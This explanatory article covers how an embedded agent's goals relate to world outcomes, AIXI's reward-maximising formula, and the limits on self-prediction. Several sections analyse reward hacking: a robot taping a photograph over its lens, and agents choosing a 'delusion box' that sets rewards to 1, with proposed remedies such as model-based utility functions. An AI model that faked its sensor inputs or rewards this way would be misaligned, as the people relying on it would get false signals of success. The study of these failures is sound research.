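# Goals as functions of outcomes for embedded agents

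## What does it mean for a goal to be a function of outcomes?

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, usually represents what an agent wants with a utility function. An agent is anything that takes in information and selects actions, such as a person or a robot. A utility function assigns a number to each element of a set, called its domain, and the agent prefers elements with higher numbers. In the most general form of the theory, the domain is the set of all outcomes. An outcome is a complete way the world could turn out, including its whole history, so two outcomes may differ only in where a grain of dust once settled.

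People do not seem to want things at that level of detail. Someone who wants tea thinks about kettles and cups and has no preference about the dust. Kettles and cups belong to her ontology, the set of states, objects or propositions an agent uses to describe the world. Every real agent's ontology is far less detailed than the world, so it is not obvious how a function of outcomes relates to an agent that cannot describe even one outcome in full.

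### Agents outside and inside their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his mind. He may be unsure which one he is playing, but he knows how each would respond to any sequence of presses. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

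A utility function over outcomes is straightforward for Alexei because he can consider every playthrough of every possible game and assign a number to each. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like him "dualistic", meaning that they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner.

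Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she models and acts on. She has no screen or controller, and her choice of action is itself a fact about her environment. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

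Of the features that distinguish an embedded agent, its size relative to its environment matters most for goals. *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of part of the same work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what an agent larger than its environment can do. It can hold an exact model of the environment, think through the consequences of every course of action and, where it is uncertain, keep in mind every way the environment could be. Assigning a number to each outcome individually requires the last of these abilities, which Emmy lacks because she is smaller than her environment.

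Another difference is that Alexei is not part of his outcomes, which contain the game, the button presses and the pixels. Emmy's outcomes include Emmy herself, with her movements, the signals from her senses and the state of her memory.

### The domain is a choice

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, has a household case that shows how much depends on the domain. Somebody wants a machine to put one apricot on a plate. The machine receives a video picture of the room and a reward signal from a person who presses a button on seeing an apricot there. To extend the case a little, suppose that the machine is a robot with an arm and a memory, and that the moment that counts is nine in the evening. At least five utility functions answer to the instruction. Each gives 1 for success and 0 for anything else, and each has a different domain:

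- **Actions:** 1 if the arm has made the placing movement.
- **Percepts** (a percept is what the agent receives through its inputs at one time step): 1 if the camera picture at nine shows an apricot on the plate.
- **Internal states:** 1 if the memory entry "apricot on plate" reads true at nine.
- **Environment states:** 1 if an apricot is on the plate at nine.
- **Whole histories:** 1 if an apricot is on the plate at nine and it came from the household's fruit bowl.

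On an ordinary evening all five agree. On odder evenings any two of them can come apart. (The robot's memory is accurate below except where the row implies otherwise.)

| What happens | Actions | Percepts | Internal states | Environment states | Histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves an apricot from the bowl to the plate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bowl held wax fruit, which the robot takes for real | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
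| The robot tapes a photograph of a full plate over the lens | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fault sets the memory entry to true and the plate is empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The arm makes the movement with an empty gripper | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot takes the apricot from a child's lunchbox | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary evening is also why people overlook the choice. Arbital offers a small formal model of this as an untested toy problem. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, E₁ stands for the apricot on the plate, and R is the reward signal. During training, the builders restrict the machine's actions, which keeps Eₘ₊₁ to Eₙ at zero. While those variables are zero, R equals E₁, so the reward arrives exactly when the apricot does. Once the builders lift the restriction, some of those variables change, and the machine can obtain R with E₁ at zero more easily than by fetching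 apricots. A goal defined on R and a goal defined on E₁ have the same value throughout training, so good behaviour in training is no evidence that the machine has one rather than the other.

Some instructions can only be expressed as functions of the whole history of states. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* separates achievement goals, which concern the final state, from maintenance goals, which concern every state visited on the way. In its example, a robot must bring Sam a coffee and a banana without making a mess. A function of the final state cannot capture the requirement to avoid making a mess, since the robot could make one and clean it up before the final state.

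"History" is ambiguous, though, because it can mean either a run or an interaction history. Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl, in *Multiagent Systems*, define a run as an alternating sequence of environment states and actions (e₀, α₀, e₁, α₁ and so on). An interaction history has percepts in place of the environment states. The agent could in principle write down its interaction history, whereas a run records the states of the world.

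Most people who give a robot an order have environment states in mind, but the robot receives only percepts and has to infer those states. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) builds this inference into the goal. The agent learns a model of its environment from its interaction history, estimates the probabilities of the hidden variables' possible values, and computes its utility from those values, weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent has little reason to tape photographs over its own lens, because it does better with more precise estimates of the hidden variables and has to keep observing to get them. This argument doesn't cover deterministic environments, where an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) develops the same idea with a utility function that takes both the interaction history and the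 model's internal history. Since the agent derives the model from its whole interaction history, the utility is still ultimately a function of that history.

A commenter on the forum post *Locality of goals* concludes that goals about the environment do not exist. In the commenter's view, "environment-based" is shorthand for a goal about inputs, outputs and internal state together, because a system can never check anything else. The commenter calls people "complex thermostats with internal state".

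The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because what an agent can check is different from what its goal ranks. While the robot is still deciding about the photograph, it has the same inputs whichever way it scores its plans. The photograph gets 1 if the robot scores plans by the picture it expects to receive, and 0 if it scores them by the plate it expects there to be. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about a machine with a reward-issuing box inside it. A machine that seeks high output from the box has a motive to tamper with it, but one that runs the expected results of its plans through the box will find that tampering scores badly.

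### From outcomes to descriptions

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs. If so, human goals attach to descriptions of the world in the first place, and a little notation helps to say how such goals relate to outcomes. Let W be the set of outcomes and D the set of descriptions that an agent's ontology allows. The representation map, φ, sends each outcome w to its description φ(w). A goal g on descriptions gives each element of D a number. The value of outcome w is then

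g(φ(w)).

About the simplest case is a thermostat that distinguishes only three bands of temperature at its sensor: cold (below 18 degrees), fine (18 to 22) and hot (above 22). The moment is again nine in the evening. D has three elements, and g gives 1 to "fine" and 0 to the others. These outcomes therefore all have value 1: one in which the sensor is at 19 degrees while a family eats dinner, one in which it is at 21 degrees while burglars empty the house, and one in which the room is freezing but a candle under the sensor keeps it at 20.

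The idea that a thermostat can have a goal has serious defenders. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed. *Locality of goals* follows Dennett in saying that a basic thermostat's goal concerns the state of its sensor, whatever the room is like. If the thermostat also had a camera, information about its position, and the ability to reason about temperature from all its inputs, its goal would have much more to do with heat in the room. In terms of the map, these additions enlarge D, so the candle and the properly heated room no longer share a description.

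φ does not stand for what the agent believes. φ(w) is the description that fits w in the agent's terms, whether or not the agent ever finds out that it fits. The robot with the wax fruit has made a mistake about which description fits, and probability theory deals with mistakes of that kind. The burglars are a different matter. The thermostat has made no mistake about them, because its descriptions leave them out.

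McCarthy already had something close to φ. He considered a detailed theory with a variable s for the state of the world, and an approximate theory with its own variable s′. Wherever the approximate theory applies, some s′ corresponds to s, and certain pairs of functions satisfy f(s) = f′(s′).

His version is more cautious than the map in two ways. The approximate theory need not apply everywhere, whereas φ gives every outcome a description, even if that description is only "none of the above". The approximate theory may also contain functions that have no counterpart in the detailed one, or whose counterparts look arbitrary once constructed. His example is deliberate action, meaning an output that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been. This makes sense in a theory that treats intentions as a component one can vary while the rest stays fixed. In a theory of complete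 world states, deliberate action may seem to have no counterpart, and a goal that mentions it would have the same problem.

### What is in dispute

The condition that a goal be a function of outcomes is easy to meet, because any φ and any g yield such a goal. Even the robot's goal on actions qualifies, since an embedded agent's outcomes include its arm movements, and a map can send each outcome to those movements and leave out the plate. Each column of the table is a function of outcomes through its own φ.

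Even when we can observe an agent's behaviour, saying that it has a utility function tells us very little until we specify the function's domain. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Rohin Shah with observing that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates that history above all others. For example, a thermostat that responded to the reading "cold" with heating on Mondays and cooling on Tuesdays would maximise some function of histories. But a goal defined on the three temperature bands cannot make both responses best unless it gives "cold" and "fine" the same number.

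The converse question, which functions of outcomes one can get from a given φ, is not trivial. A function U on outcomes has the form g(φ(w)) exactly when it gives the same number to any two outcomes that share a description. If it does, g(d) is the number U gives to every outcome with description d. Otherwise no g works, because g's only input is the description. The available functions are therefore those that are constant on every cell, where a cell is the set of all outcomes with a given description. The thermostat has three cells, so if the only values are 0 and 1, there are 2³ = 8 available functions, however many outcomes the world has. Every function of outcomes is available only if φ is one-to-one, which means that no two outcomes share a description.

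For an agent embedded in the world, with an ontology D and a map φ, we can now ask precisely which functions of outcomes its goals can induce, who can specify those functions, and whether outcomes are the right place to start.

An engineer can say which outcomes count as "fine" for a thermostat, namely those in which its sensor reads between 18 and 22 degrees, but the thermostat has no terms in which to express this. The engineer is to the thermostat roughly as Alexei is to his game, and nobody inside Emmy's world is in that position with respect to Emmy. The algebra does not settle whether g(φ(w)) counts as her goal. One may hold that it is still a mathematical fact about her, even if no one in her world could write the function out. Or one may doubt that it is her goal, because she can write out g but not g(φ(w)).

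One tradition in decision theory defines preferences over propositions instead of complete outcomes. The forum post *On Goal-Models* objects that utility functions are "global but shallow". They score any state or trajectory, so they tend to depend on simple features that can be evaluated in nearly every possible world, such as the consumption of a basket of goods. The post proposes replacing them with goal-models, which are "local but deep" models of how the agent wants the world to be. An architect with a cathedral in mind knows in detail how its parts should fit together, but may have no sensible answer about how far some other cathedral falls short. The post concedes that the idea is still not fully formed, and one commenter points out that a goal-model will sometimes yield a preference ordering anyway, perhaps only a partial one or one for a limited range of cases, which makes goal-models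 less different from utility functions than they first appear.

The notation above starts with an ontology, and the goal then assigns numbers to its elements. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions this order. In its framework, the ontology and the numbers emerge together from the agent's goal, and a state is a class of probability distributions over experiences that are equivalent with respect to that goal. This fits the thermostat rather well, since the only reason to draw lines at 18 and 22 degrees is to keep a room comfortable. It fits the tea drinker less well, because her concept of a kettle serves many goals and she had it before she had most of them.

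## How does AIXI specify its goal?

AIXI's goal is to maximize the sum of the numbers it receives through one of its inputs. This goal is not fine-grained, even though AIXI has unlimited computing power and stands outside its environment, so it can consider every environment it might be in, in full detail. Lack of room to represent the environment therefore can't be the only thing that keeps an agent from having a fine-grained goal.

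### The loop and the hypotheses

AIXI interacts with its environment for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment reads them and writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other machine cannot read. Events in the environment that don't affect a percept happen only on the environment's work tape.

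AIXI does not know which program the environment is running, so it considers all of them. Each program q takes a sequence of actions and prints a sequence of percepts, and is a hypothesis about the environment. U is a universal machine, which can run any program, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the sequence of percepts that q prints in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. Deterministic programs are enough because an environment with randomness is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

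Every program q starts with the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces this to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest. AIXI drops a program when its output differs from the percepts AIXI has received, and the remaining programs keep their weights. The class covers every computable environment, but not one that contains AIXI, because AIXI is itself incomputable, as *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes.

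### The formula

The weight of a whole history, written ξ, is the total weight of the programs that would produce it:

ξ(a₁o₁r₁ … aₘoₘrₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

In cycle k, AIXI then takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ(a₁o₁r₁ … aₘoₘrₘ).

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- ξ says how much weight a complete history has, past and future. Programs that the past has already refuted contribute nothing to it.
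- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the sum of the rewards from the present cycle to the last.
- Σ(oₘrₘ) adds up the results for every percept that could arrive in cycle m. This is an average in all but name, since Hutter leaves out a constant factor that makes no difference to which action comes out best.
- max(aₘ) selects the best action for cycle m, given everything that has happened before it.
- The dots stand for the same pair, a maximum and a sum, in each of the cycles between k and m.
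- arg max(aₖ) returns the best present action itself, where max would return its score.

AIXI's calculation can be done by hand for a small case with two cycles and only two programs as possible environments, instead of infinitely many. In each cycle, the agent takes action 0 or 1 and receives a reward of 0 or 1, with no observations. The program q₀ is 3 bits long and rewards action 0 in both cycles, while q₁ is 5 bits long and rewards action 1 in both cycles. The weight of q₀ is therefore 2⁻³ = 4/32, and the weight of q₁ is 2⁻⁵ = 1/32.

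Suppose AIXI starts with action 0. A reward of 1 means the environment is q₀, and a reward of 0 means it is q₁. Either way, AIXI can then choose the action that gets a reward of 1 in the second cycle. The total reward is 2 under q₀ and 1 under q₁, so starting with 0 scores 2 × 4/32 + 1 × 1/32 = 9/32. By the same reasoning, starting with 1 scores 1 × 4/32 + 2 × 1/32 = 6/32, so AIXI starts with 0.

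The second action can depend on the first reward because the maxima and sums alternate. Otherwise, AIXI would have to choose both actions at the outset, and its best choice would be to take 0 twice, which scores 8/32.

Hutter has a harsher pair of environments, in which the first action settles all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 forever and action 1 to a reward of 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are reversed. With the same weights as before, AIXI takes action 0 again. If the longer program is the true one, AIXI finds out after one cycle, when it can no longer change its rewards. Any agent that doesn't know the environment has the same problem, so no agent can do well in both. AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward over all computable environments when simpler ones count for more.

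### A goal about percepts

The calculation in the worked case did not depend on how q₀ and q₁ work internally, because a program affects the formula only through its length and the percepts it prints.

Suppose the program q₀ simulates a kitchen in which action 0 puts an apricot on a plate, and a person who sees it presses a reward button. Another program, q₂, simulates a kitchen in which action 0 holds up a photograph of an apricot, and the person is fooled and presses the button. If the two programs print the same percepts for every sequence of actions, AIXI adds their weights and in effect treats them as a single hypothesis.

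For AIXI, an outcome consists of a program, the actions, and everything that appears on the program's work tape. The representation map φ sends each outcome to its sequence of rewards, and g adds the rewards up. With two cycles and rewards of 0 or 1, there are four possible descriptions and three possible values, regardless of what else happens in the kitchen. Observations matter only as evidence about future rewards.

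More computing power would not change this. AIXI can already simulate both kitchens, including the sugar in the bowl, but it would give them the same value even if somebody told it which one it was in. An embedded agent's goal may be coarse-grained because the agent lacks the capacity to represent a finer one, whereas AIXI's is coarse-grained because of the domain on which Hutter defined it.

Hutter had a practical reason for using a reward channel. He writes that the agent's users will eventually be its environment, and that they want to be the ones who dictate what is good and what is wrong. The channel lets them do so without writing down their wishes in advance.

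AIXI's goal could be said to concern the world, because Genewein and colleagues describe an environment as including a reward function, which gives a number to every combination of an action and a change in the environment's state. On this description, the reward is a fact about whichever states produce the number, and these need not be the states the designers had in mind. In the second kitchen, for example, the reward function gives 1 to a photograph.

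### The delusion box

The consequences are clearest when the agent can modify its own inputs. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents closely modeled on AIXI in environments that may contain a "delusion box", which sits between the environment and the agent's inputs. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program d for the box. When the environment sends a percept e, the agent receives d(e). The agent can choose a d that leaves every percept unchanged, or one that replaces every reward with 1.

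The box does not require the agent to be embedded. AIXI's hypotheses already include environments that contain such a box, and nothing in those environments can alter the agent's hardware or goal.

Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r < 1 be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box has an expected reward of at least P, since the reward is 1 if the box exists and at least 0 otherwise. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most rP + (1 − P), since the reward is at most 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.71 for r = 0.6 and 0.91 for r = 0.9. Exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1 if the box exists, so in that case the agent ends up using it.

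This argument is not a complete proof, as *Model-based Utility Functions* notes when restating it. Hutter was more hopeful about a robot with AIXI for a brain. He thought it would probably not take "drugs", his word for hacking the reward system, because death would leave it with little long-term reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. His reason applies only to reward hacks that endanger the robot, and it gives the robot no motive to care about the plate.

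Defining the goal on observations instead of reward doesn't help much either. Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent. The first maximises reward, the second gets utility when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and the third gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly. All three will use the box, since it can supply the reward, observations that show the goal as reached, or observations that are trivial to predict. The fourth agent seeks knowledge and values histories that it considered improbable. It does not consistently choose the box, because it learns nothing new from inputs that it has programmed itself. But seeking surprises is a very particular goal, and of little use to somebody who wants something else, such as an apricot.

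### Utility functions on histories

The simplest way to give AIXI another goal is to replace the bracketed sum of rewards in its formula with some other function. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that maximises the expected value of a utility function on interaction histories. This function needn't depend on rewards, and they prove that an optimal policy exists as long as the function is continuous.

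Continuity here means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its value to any desired precision. Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a well-defined utility function that lacks continuity and has no best policy. An agent may take action 1 whenever it wants, and if it first does so in cycle t, its total utility is 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more cycle is always slightly better, but waiting forever yields zero.

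They also found that defining utility only on infinite histories is not enough. Some programs print percepts and then stop, and no algorithm can exclude them all in advance. Researchers have usually interpreted the probability lost this way as the agent's chance of death, in which case the utility function also needs a value for every history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation, and they propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about how the history continues. Their formula assumes the worst continuation, although they admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

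The choice can reverse which action the agent prefers. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses action 2, the interaction ends with probability 1/2. Rewards in cycle t are multiplied by 2^(−t), so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If a break means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, because the agent becomes less and less likely to survive to receive later rewards. If a break means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per cycle, since this environment has no reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter note that always taking action 2 is then worth more than 2/3. Calculating the value gives 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2. The two agents assign the same value to every infinite history and differ only in how they value histories that end.

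A utility function on histories can discourage the agent from using the delusion box, because histories contain actions as well as percepts. If the designers know that action 7 covers the lens, they can give a low value to every history in which the agent takes action 7 and then sees an apricot. In an unknown environment they don't know which action covers the lens, so the function has to determine this from the history. Even then, if the kitchen with the apricot and the kitchen with the photograph produce the same history, the function gives them the same value.

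### Hibbard's proposal

Model-based utility functions, which score a history by the hidden variables that the agent infers from it, are one way to construct such a function. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed them with his own case in mind. His dogs are out of sight, he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because of what his mental model says about them. The agent's model in *Model-based Utility Functions* is the single program λ that best explains its history, counting both how well the program fits and how short it is. The utility of a history h is then

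u(h) = Σ P(z | h, λ) · u(h, z),

where z runs over the possible histories of λ's internal states, and P(z | h, λ) is the probability of each, given what the agent has done and seen.

The environment in his worked example has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, v takes the previous value of r, and s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, s gets the opposite value instead. The agent observes s and v but never r, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches r. The environment also includes a delusion box, which lets the agent overwrite both observations with values it chooses.

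An agent that watches s always knows the next r, so it can score 1 at every step. If it overwrites its observations, it has to calculate s without seeing it, and one unnoticed exception makes the calculation wrong. After 69 steps, the chance that an exception has occurred is about 50%, so the agent doesn't overwrite its observations.

The drawback is that the designers have to write the utility function before the model exists, so they cannot refer to r by name. In the example, they ask for the variable that does not appear in the observations and hope that the learned model contains exactly one. For an agent in the real world, the specification might be that John Smith is healthy, and the agent must find the parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and his health. If it cannot find them, it fails or keeps searching. If a longer history makes a different program the best explanation,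 it may have to start the search again. The method won't work if the designers know nothing about the environment.

The agent also needs an accurate model. Hibbard accepts this in a note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (wireheading is an agent's tampering with its own reward). He answers that an inaccurate model leads to simpler disasters anyway. For example, somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair comparison of dangers, but it does not help an agent whose model predicts every percept correctly and is still wrong about what is on the plate.

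Defining utility on states does not by itself prevent wireheading either. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes the agent's delusion in the state, so the reward the agent observes after the delusion has altered it is also a function of the state. An agent that maximises this observed reward prefers states in which the delusion fixes it at 1. The paper notes Hibbard's view that his proposal differs in spirit from the functions it analyses. His example supports this, because the agent cannot change r by altering its observations. But this protection comes from the choice of r, and a designer who chose a variable closer to the sensors would lose it.

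### Whose internal state?

A more ambitious proposal keeps AIXI's full set of programs and gives each program q a utility function u_q, which takes the state on q's work tape as input. AIXI then maximises the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) · u_q over the programs that fit the history. The two kitchens can now have different values, because the designers can give 1 to the program with an apricot on the plate and 0 to the program with a photograph. They can handle delusion boxes the same way, by giving 0 to the apparent success in every program in which an action merely fakes the picture.

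The result is still formally a utility function on histories. If U(h) is the average of u_q over the programs q that fit a history h, weighted by their lengths, then an agent that maximises U makes all the same choices. The proposal therefore allows no behaviour that functions on histories don't already allow. It does give a reason for choosing one such function over another, and that reason depends on being able to say what a program's state represents.

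That is harder than it looks, because many programs print the same percepts. Take four of them:

- Program A simulates the kitchen and keeps a bit that is 1 when the apricot is on the plate.
- Program B is the same except that its bit is 0 when the apricot is on the plate, with every instruction that uses the bit adjusted to match.
- Program C simulates the kitchen atom by atom and has no bit for the apricot.
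- Program D contains no kitchen, only an enormous table that lists the percepts for each sequence of actions.

A utility function that reads the bit gives A and B opposite values at every moment, and C and D have no such bit for it to read. Such duplicates are harmless for the original AIXI, because only their output matters. Hutter relies on them in a footnote to justify weighting programs by length, without a more elaborate measure of complexity, since every program has an equivalent that is about as short as possible.

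Evidence also cannot settle which duplicate is right. If A is two bits shorter than B, AIXI gives A four times the weight of B. Any percept that refuted one would refute the other, so this ratio never changes. If these are the only two programs, an apricot on the plate has an expected value of 0.8 and an empty plate 0.2, and the agent still wants the apricot. But program lengths depend on the choice of the universal machine U. On a machine for which B is two bits shorter, the values are swapped and the agent clears apricots off plates. For this kind of goal, the choice of U can therefore determine what the agent wants, although theorists often treat that choice as irrelevant in the long run, as Genewein and colleagues mention, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed increase in program length.

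The designers could read the bit one way in A and the other way in B, since both programs describe the same kitchen, but they would then need a rule for telling when two programs describe the same world. Identical output cannot be the rule, because the programs for the kitchen with the apricot and the kitchen with the photograph also have identical output, and the designers want to tell those two worlds apart. Any rule has to draw on something besides percepts, such as a theory of what makes a pattern on a tape represent an apricot.

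Hibbard's agent avoids the question by using only the shortest program that fits its observations. In his example, this selects the model he wanted. A model that stored the opposite of r would fit the observations equally well, but its rules would need extra negations, making it longer. An agent that adopted this model would choose the opposite of r at every step and give itself the maximum score. But there is no general reason to expect the shortest program in a given language to contain the variables that the agent's designers care about.

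All this assumes that one of the programs models the environment exactly. If none does, AIXI can still predict well using programs that approximate its percepts. But these programs get their weight from how well they predict camera images, so the program states that a utility function takes as input may be wrong about the apricot.

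## Why can an agent inside the world not represent it exactly?

The usual answer, that the agent is smaller than the world and so cannot hold a full model of it, conflates four arguments. These concern the agent's size, the need for a complete model to include the agent itself, the limits on observing and predicting the world from inside it, and computability. Some of them restrict what an agent can describe, and others restrict only what it can find out.

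### Counting states

Suppose the world consists of five switches, each on or off, and two of them make up the agent. The world then has 2⁵ = 32 possible states and the agent has 2² = 4. Each agent state occurs in eight world states, one for every setting of the other three switches. The agent is identical in all eight, so it cannot represent which of them the world is in. In general, if the agent has n of the world's N bits, each agent state occurs in 2^(N−n) world states. Even if only one bit is outside the agent, the agent has too few states to have a different one for each world state.

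The argument works only if the world is finite, because an infinite set can be paired off with a part of itself, as when each whole number is paired with its double. Something outside the agent must also be able to vary while the agent stays the same. If the laws forced the other three switches to follow the agent's two, only four states would be possible, and the agent's state would determine which one was actual. This exception matters little in practice, since nobody's memory determines the position of every grain of dust. Outcomes are whole histories, so there are far more of them than there are states. Five switches that can change freely at each of ten steps have 2⁵⁰ possible histories, or about 10¹⁵.

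An agent with n bits of memory can hold at most 2ⁿ different descriptions, so if its memory is only ten bits smaller than the world, at most one in 1,024 possible states of the world can have its own description. This doesn't rule out an exact description of the actual world, which may be one of those states. For example, "All the switches are off" describes a million switches exactly.

A goal also has to cover states that never occur, because an agent uses it to compare plans and carries out only one of them. Even an agent with an exact description of the actual world would have to lump most of the alternatives together. It could still give every state a value without listing any, by applying a simple rule such as "the more switches that are on, the better". But its goal cannot depend on telling all of those states apart in its own descriptions.

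### A model with itself inside

MIRI gives another reason. The agent is part of its environment, so a fully detailed model of the environment has to include a fully detailed model of the agent. This self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, which leaves no room to model anything else. In the same way, a hundred-page notebook can't hold both a word-for-word copy of itself and a remark about the weather, because the copy would fill all hundred pages. The copy would also have to contain a copy of itself, and so on without end.

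But a complete description of something need not be a copy of it. In 1938 the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved what is now called the recursion theorem. In one version, for any computable procedure t that takes the text of a program and an input, there is a program r whose result on every input y is t(r, y). So for anything a computer can do with the text of a program, there is a program that does it with its own text.

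The trick also works in English:

Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces the instruction itself. The quoted half describes the unquoted half, and the quoted half needs no separate description because the writer produces it by adding quotation marks. In a program, one part stores the text of the other part. When the other part runs, it reads the stored text and works out what the storing part must look like. The program then has its own full text and can use it, for example to count its own instructions. This avoids a regress because the program stores only half of its description and computes the other half when needed.

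MIRI concedes that an agent may be smaller than the world and still contain the right model of it. Such an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to infer their consequences only very approximately. So the regress argument does not show that a complete description of the world is too big for an agent inside it, though two difficulties remain.

First, a program's text stays fixed while its memory changes. Suppose a robot has 1,000 bits of memory and uses 600 of them to record the memory's current contents. The record has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible settings and the memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so many different memory contents must share the same record. This is the counting argument applied to the robot alone. The robot could reconstruct an earlier state by rerunning its program from the start, but the rerun needs memory of its own.

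The other difficulty is speed. Suppose a program makes a decision by simulating itself to the end and reading off the decision. If it takes T steps in all, and each simulated step takes at least one real step, then the simulation alone takes at least T steps, and reporting the result takes at least one more. T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible, so the program never decides. MIRI describes the same endless loop for two players who each run the other's computation to see what the other will do. This argument does not rule out shortcuts, such as working out the result of a loop that adds 1 a million times without running it, but a program has no general method for finding them.

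A robot might have an exact description of the kitchen, consisting of the laws of physics and the initial conditions, but be unable to tell whether that description implies there will be an apricot on the plate at nine. MIRI calls this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. If the robot's goal is defined on exact descriptions, it has a definite value for this one, but the robot cannot work out that value.

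### Observing and predicting from inside

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, so an agent inside the world cannot always determine the world's exact state by measuring it. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they change deterministically. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem as saying that two states of the whole are indistinguishable to the observer if they leave the observer in the same state, and that at least one such pair exists in any non-trivial case. For classical systems, it explains this by the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole, so Breuer's result in that case is the counting argument in the language of physics.

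Counting leaves open whether there is any particular yes-or-no question that an agent cannot answer. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, shows that there always is. He starts from the fact that devices for observation, prediction and memory have a common structure, which he describes with functions on U, the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow:

- X(u) is how somebody has set up the device in history u, including which question it is to answer.
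- Y(u) is the device's answer in history u, "yes" or "no". Each answer occurs in some history.
- Γ(u) is the quantity in question, for instance tomorrow's weather.

The device "infers" Γ if, for every value Γ can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does Γ have this value?" in every history with that setup. This standard is generous because it counts answers that are correct by accident.

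*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later paper by Wolpert, gives the simplest form of the proof that every device fails to infer some Γ. Let Γ be Y, the device's own answer. To infer Y, the device needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer 'no'?" If it answers "yes", its answer is not "no", so "yes" is wrong. If it answers "no", its answer is "no", so the correct answer was "yes". No setup can guarantee a correct answer, so the device does not infer Y.

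The argument also works when the question is about a lamp rather than about the device itself. Suppose a forecasting machine answers at eleven o'clock by switching on a green lamp for "yes" or a red one for "no", and the lamp stays on all day. At ten, somebody asks it whether the red lamp will be on at noon. Answering "yes" turns on the green lamp and answering "no" turns on the red one, so either forecast is false. Wolpert does the same thing for the whole universe. He takes all the states in which the machine answers "yes", lets the laws of physics carry them forward to noon, and asks the machine whether the universe will then be outside the resulting set.

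Faster computers would not help, because Wolpert notes that the result holds even for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. It also holds in a deterministic universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and even if somebody writes the correct answer into the machine's program. The mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire future from complete knowledge of the present. Wolpert's theorem means that no such intellect can be part of the universe it predicts and always be right. Adding a second intellect to handle the cases the first gets wrong does not solve the problem, because the two together form a device to which the theorem also applies.

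Two agents also cannot each infer the other, provided that the setup of one doesn't restrict the setup of the other. Wolpert imagines asking Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asking Alice whether Bob is not thinking "yes". If Bob is right, their answers are the same, and if Alice is right, their answers are opposite. Both can't be true, so at least one of them must be wrong.

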